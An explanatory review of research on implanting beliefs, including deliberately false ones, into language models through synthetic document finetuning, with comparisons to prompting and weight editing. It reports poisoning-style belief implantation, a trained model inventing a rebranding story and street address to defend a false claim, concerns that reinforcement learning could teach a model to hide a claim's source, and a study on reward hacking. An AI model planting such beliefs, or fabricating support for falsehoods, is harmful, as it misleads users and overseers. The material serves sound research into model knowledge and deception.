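The cake claim counts as egregious. For comparison, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim and kept the best one. They also split each description into single statements and inserted them with AlphaEdit, the method that edits weights directly while protecting a sample of other facts.

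This research aimed to measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It counts a model as "believing" a claim if the model behaves as though the claim were true.

**Generality.** The researchers first tested whether the model uses an implanted claim when the user doesn't mention it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Models given the claims through SDF or a prompt generally applied them in such tasks, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The effect of SDF also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

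The researchers then challenged the models on the implanted claims, one of which was that in August 2022 Kansas voters had approved, by 52% to 48%, an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. In fact, 59% of voters rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model repeated the false result and attributed it to "verified information". The prompted model went back to the true result. The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, so the edit had failed to implant the false claim.

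Across the 24 claims, SDF models usually kept their answers through four rounds of debate with another language model and often tried to persuade it, whereas prompted models often gave in.

Reasoning before answering made little difference either. Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason, still answered 450°F after SDF, although its reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice for cakes. Across the six claims tested this way, the model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The edited models in Ren and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, often recalled the old fact as they reasoned. A likely explanation is that the documents connect the claim to many reasons and details, any of which can lead the model back to the claim.

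For the third test, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. For the cake claim, the implant would pass only if the probe labelled 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Both SDF and prompting did well on this test, except on the most egregious claims. But prompted models abandon the same claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

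A stricter probe mistook fewer false claims for true ones. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not touched. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim may not mean the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have relied partly on words for surprise, which are much more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text.

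SDF was clearly the best of the three methods, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit links a subject to a new object, and many clauses in the descriptions don't fit that form, such as one giving the margin by which an amendment passed. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement did not help consistently. AlphaEdit might still do better on a birthday or a place of death, which needs no surrounding story.

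### Why plausible claims are easier to implant

Claims that contradict basic knowledge remained brittle even after synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When researchers showed models true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, the models often chose the true one for these claims.

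The original model's probabilities help to predict these failures. Before any training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked.

That is encouraging for real corrections, which are rarely absurd. Turing's place of death resembles the claims about events before the cutoff, and a new chancellor resembles those about events after it. However, the results for events after the cutoff probably overstate the effect of SDF. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events often had not happened. The model already leaned towards many of the false versions before SDF.

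### Thousands of documents for one fact

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Implanting a claim typically began to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For egregious claims, adding more documents continued to help.

When the total amount of training was held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked about as well for the more plausible claims. One claim that was harder to instill was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment, which code reviewers skip. Cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in that claim from 80% to 50%.

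Varied documents helped models more on indirect questions than on direct ones. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, models did about as well when asked about the claim itself, but much worse when they had to apply it elsewhere. A developer who tested only direct questions would therefore miss most of the benefit of varied documents.

A thorough correction therefore requires a full training run rather than a quick update. If each of 1,000 corrections needed 10,000 documents of 500 tokens, they would require 5 billion tokens in total, more than the entire Wikipedia collection that Zhao and colleagues used to train their lookup models. Corrections on related subjects might share documents, but the experiments don't show how many documents that would save.

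### Claims that turn up where they don't belong

Training on so many documents about one subject can make a model bring it up too often. Models trained without the web texts and the tag sometimes mentioned the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. In one case, the researchers implanted the claim that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy could then mention Relyvrio.

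The web texts reduce unwanted mentions of the subject by giving the model practice on other subjects. The tag reduces them further because it precedes every document about the claim, so the model learns to bring up the subject after the tag, which users' questions never contain. Together, the web texts and the tag removed most of the unwanted mentions with little loss of belief, but the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than before training. Training on fewer documents also reduced the mentions, but it weakened the belief.

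An older concern is that teaching a model new facts makes it less reliable about others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short questions, some with answers it had not known. It learned those answers more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. The experiment used questions and answers, so its results may not carry over to documents.

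A newer test suggests that SDF can make a model more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The average probability that the models gave to "real" rose from 0.8% before training to 34.3% after for the invented things, and stayed at about 95% for real things. It is unclear whether the web texts and the tag would have prevented this.

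### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid a separate training run for every claim. They trained a single model on documents about many different false claims, and put each document's claim before it in a marked field of the prompt. They hoped the model would learn to treat anything in that field as its own knowledge, including claims it had never trained on.

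An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source, even in its thinking. On simple questions about new claims, the rate of belief was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on false claims from other collections.

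Another test measured how often the models kept these beliefs when a user argued against them. The user first asks whether a claim is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations. The trained model did so in 47%, and in 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on a claim without citing the prompt. Models with SDF on a single claim still asserted it more often than the trained model did, before or after reinforcement learning.

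Reinforcement learning of this kind could teach a model to hide where it got a claim. To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers converted the model's internal vectors into ranked lists of words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false claim, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The trained model, before reinforcement learning, averaged 0.01 for both.

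This is consistent with real belief, but the training also cut the count for false statements outside the marked field, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may therefore have become worse at noticing falsehoods in prompts generally. It also gave invented things an 11.6% probability of being real, compared with 0.8% before training and 34.3% after SDF on a single claim.

The method also looks less promising in a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, which mostly learned to follow the field openly. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

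### Why firmness is no evidence of truth

Trained models can make up details to support a falsehood. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, the prompt included the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user pointed out that, according to Apple's website, the company began in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion, and gave a street address for the Seattle office.

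The apparent reliability of the training documents also makes little difference. Slocum and colleagues removed the experts and institutions from their documents, or replaced them with famous ones, and neither change had much effect. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The original model could easily recognize such documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims. The only change that completely prevented implantation was training the model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that the claim was true.

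Outside evidence changed the models' answers more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, SDF models stopped making many of their false claims. But a search result that supported a falsehood moved the original model about as far toward the falsehood, because the models' answers followed whatever text they had just been given.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" shows at most how strongly training has established its answer. In an ordinary model, a strongly established answer may often be true, because most of what many independent documents repeat is correct. But training can also make a model stick to errors it repeats consistently, which semantic entropy fails to detect.

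### Doubts about belief, scale and repeated corrections

In some studies, SDF changed less than the cake example suggests. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks or its answers to loosely related questions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour. Both studies concern values as much as facts, so they are weaker evidence about correcting a date or a name.

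Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* repeats some earlier SDF experiments. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs, and that the measures are the main problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may be playing a role or hold a claim only in some contexts.

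Slocum and colleagues partly address the worry about role-play. They compared SDF models with a model they had told to pretend, in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model abandoned subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the SDF models did. But the gravity example shows that belief can depend on context even after SDF.

In tests of SDF on models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also accepted them readily, although it had to be trained on generated conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents. But the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable, and they can think for much longer than the 1,200 tokens at which Slocum and colleagues stopped. Developers might also train future models to question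 what they have learned, which could make both falsehoods and corrections harder to implant.

Most of these experiments implanted one claim in a fresh copy of a model, but a deployed model would need many corrections. Some facts would also need correcting more than once. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of documents saying that Friedrich Merz is Germany's chancellor, it would have to train the model on documents contradicting them when he leaves office. The experiments don't show whether that second correction would be harder than the first.
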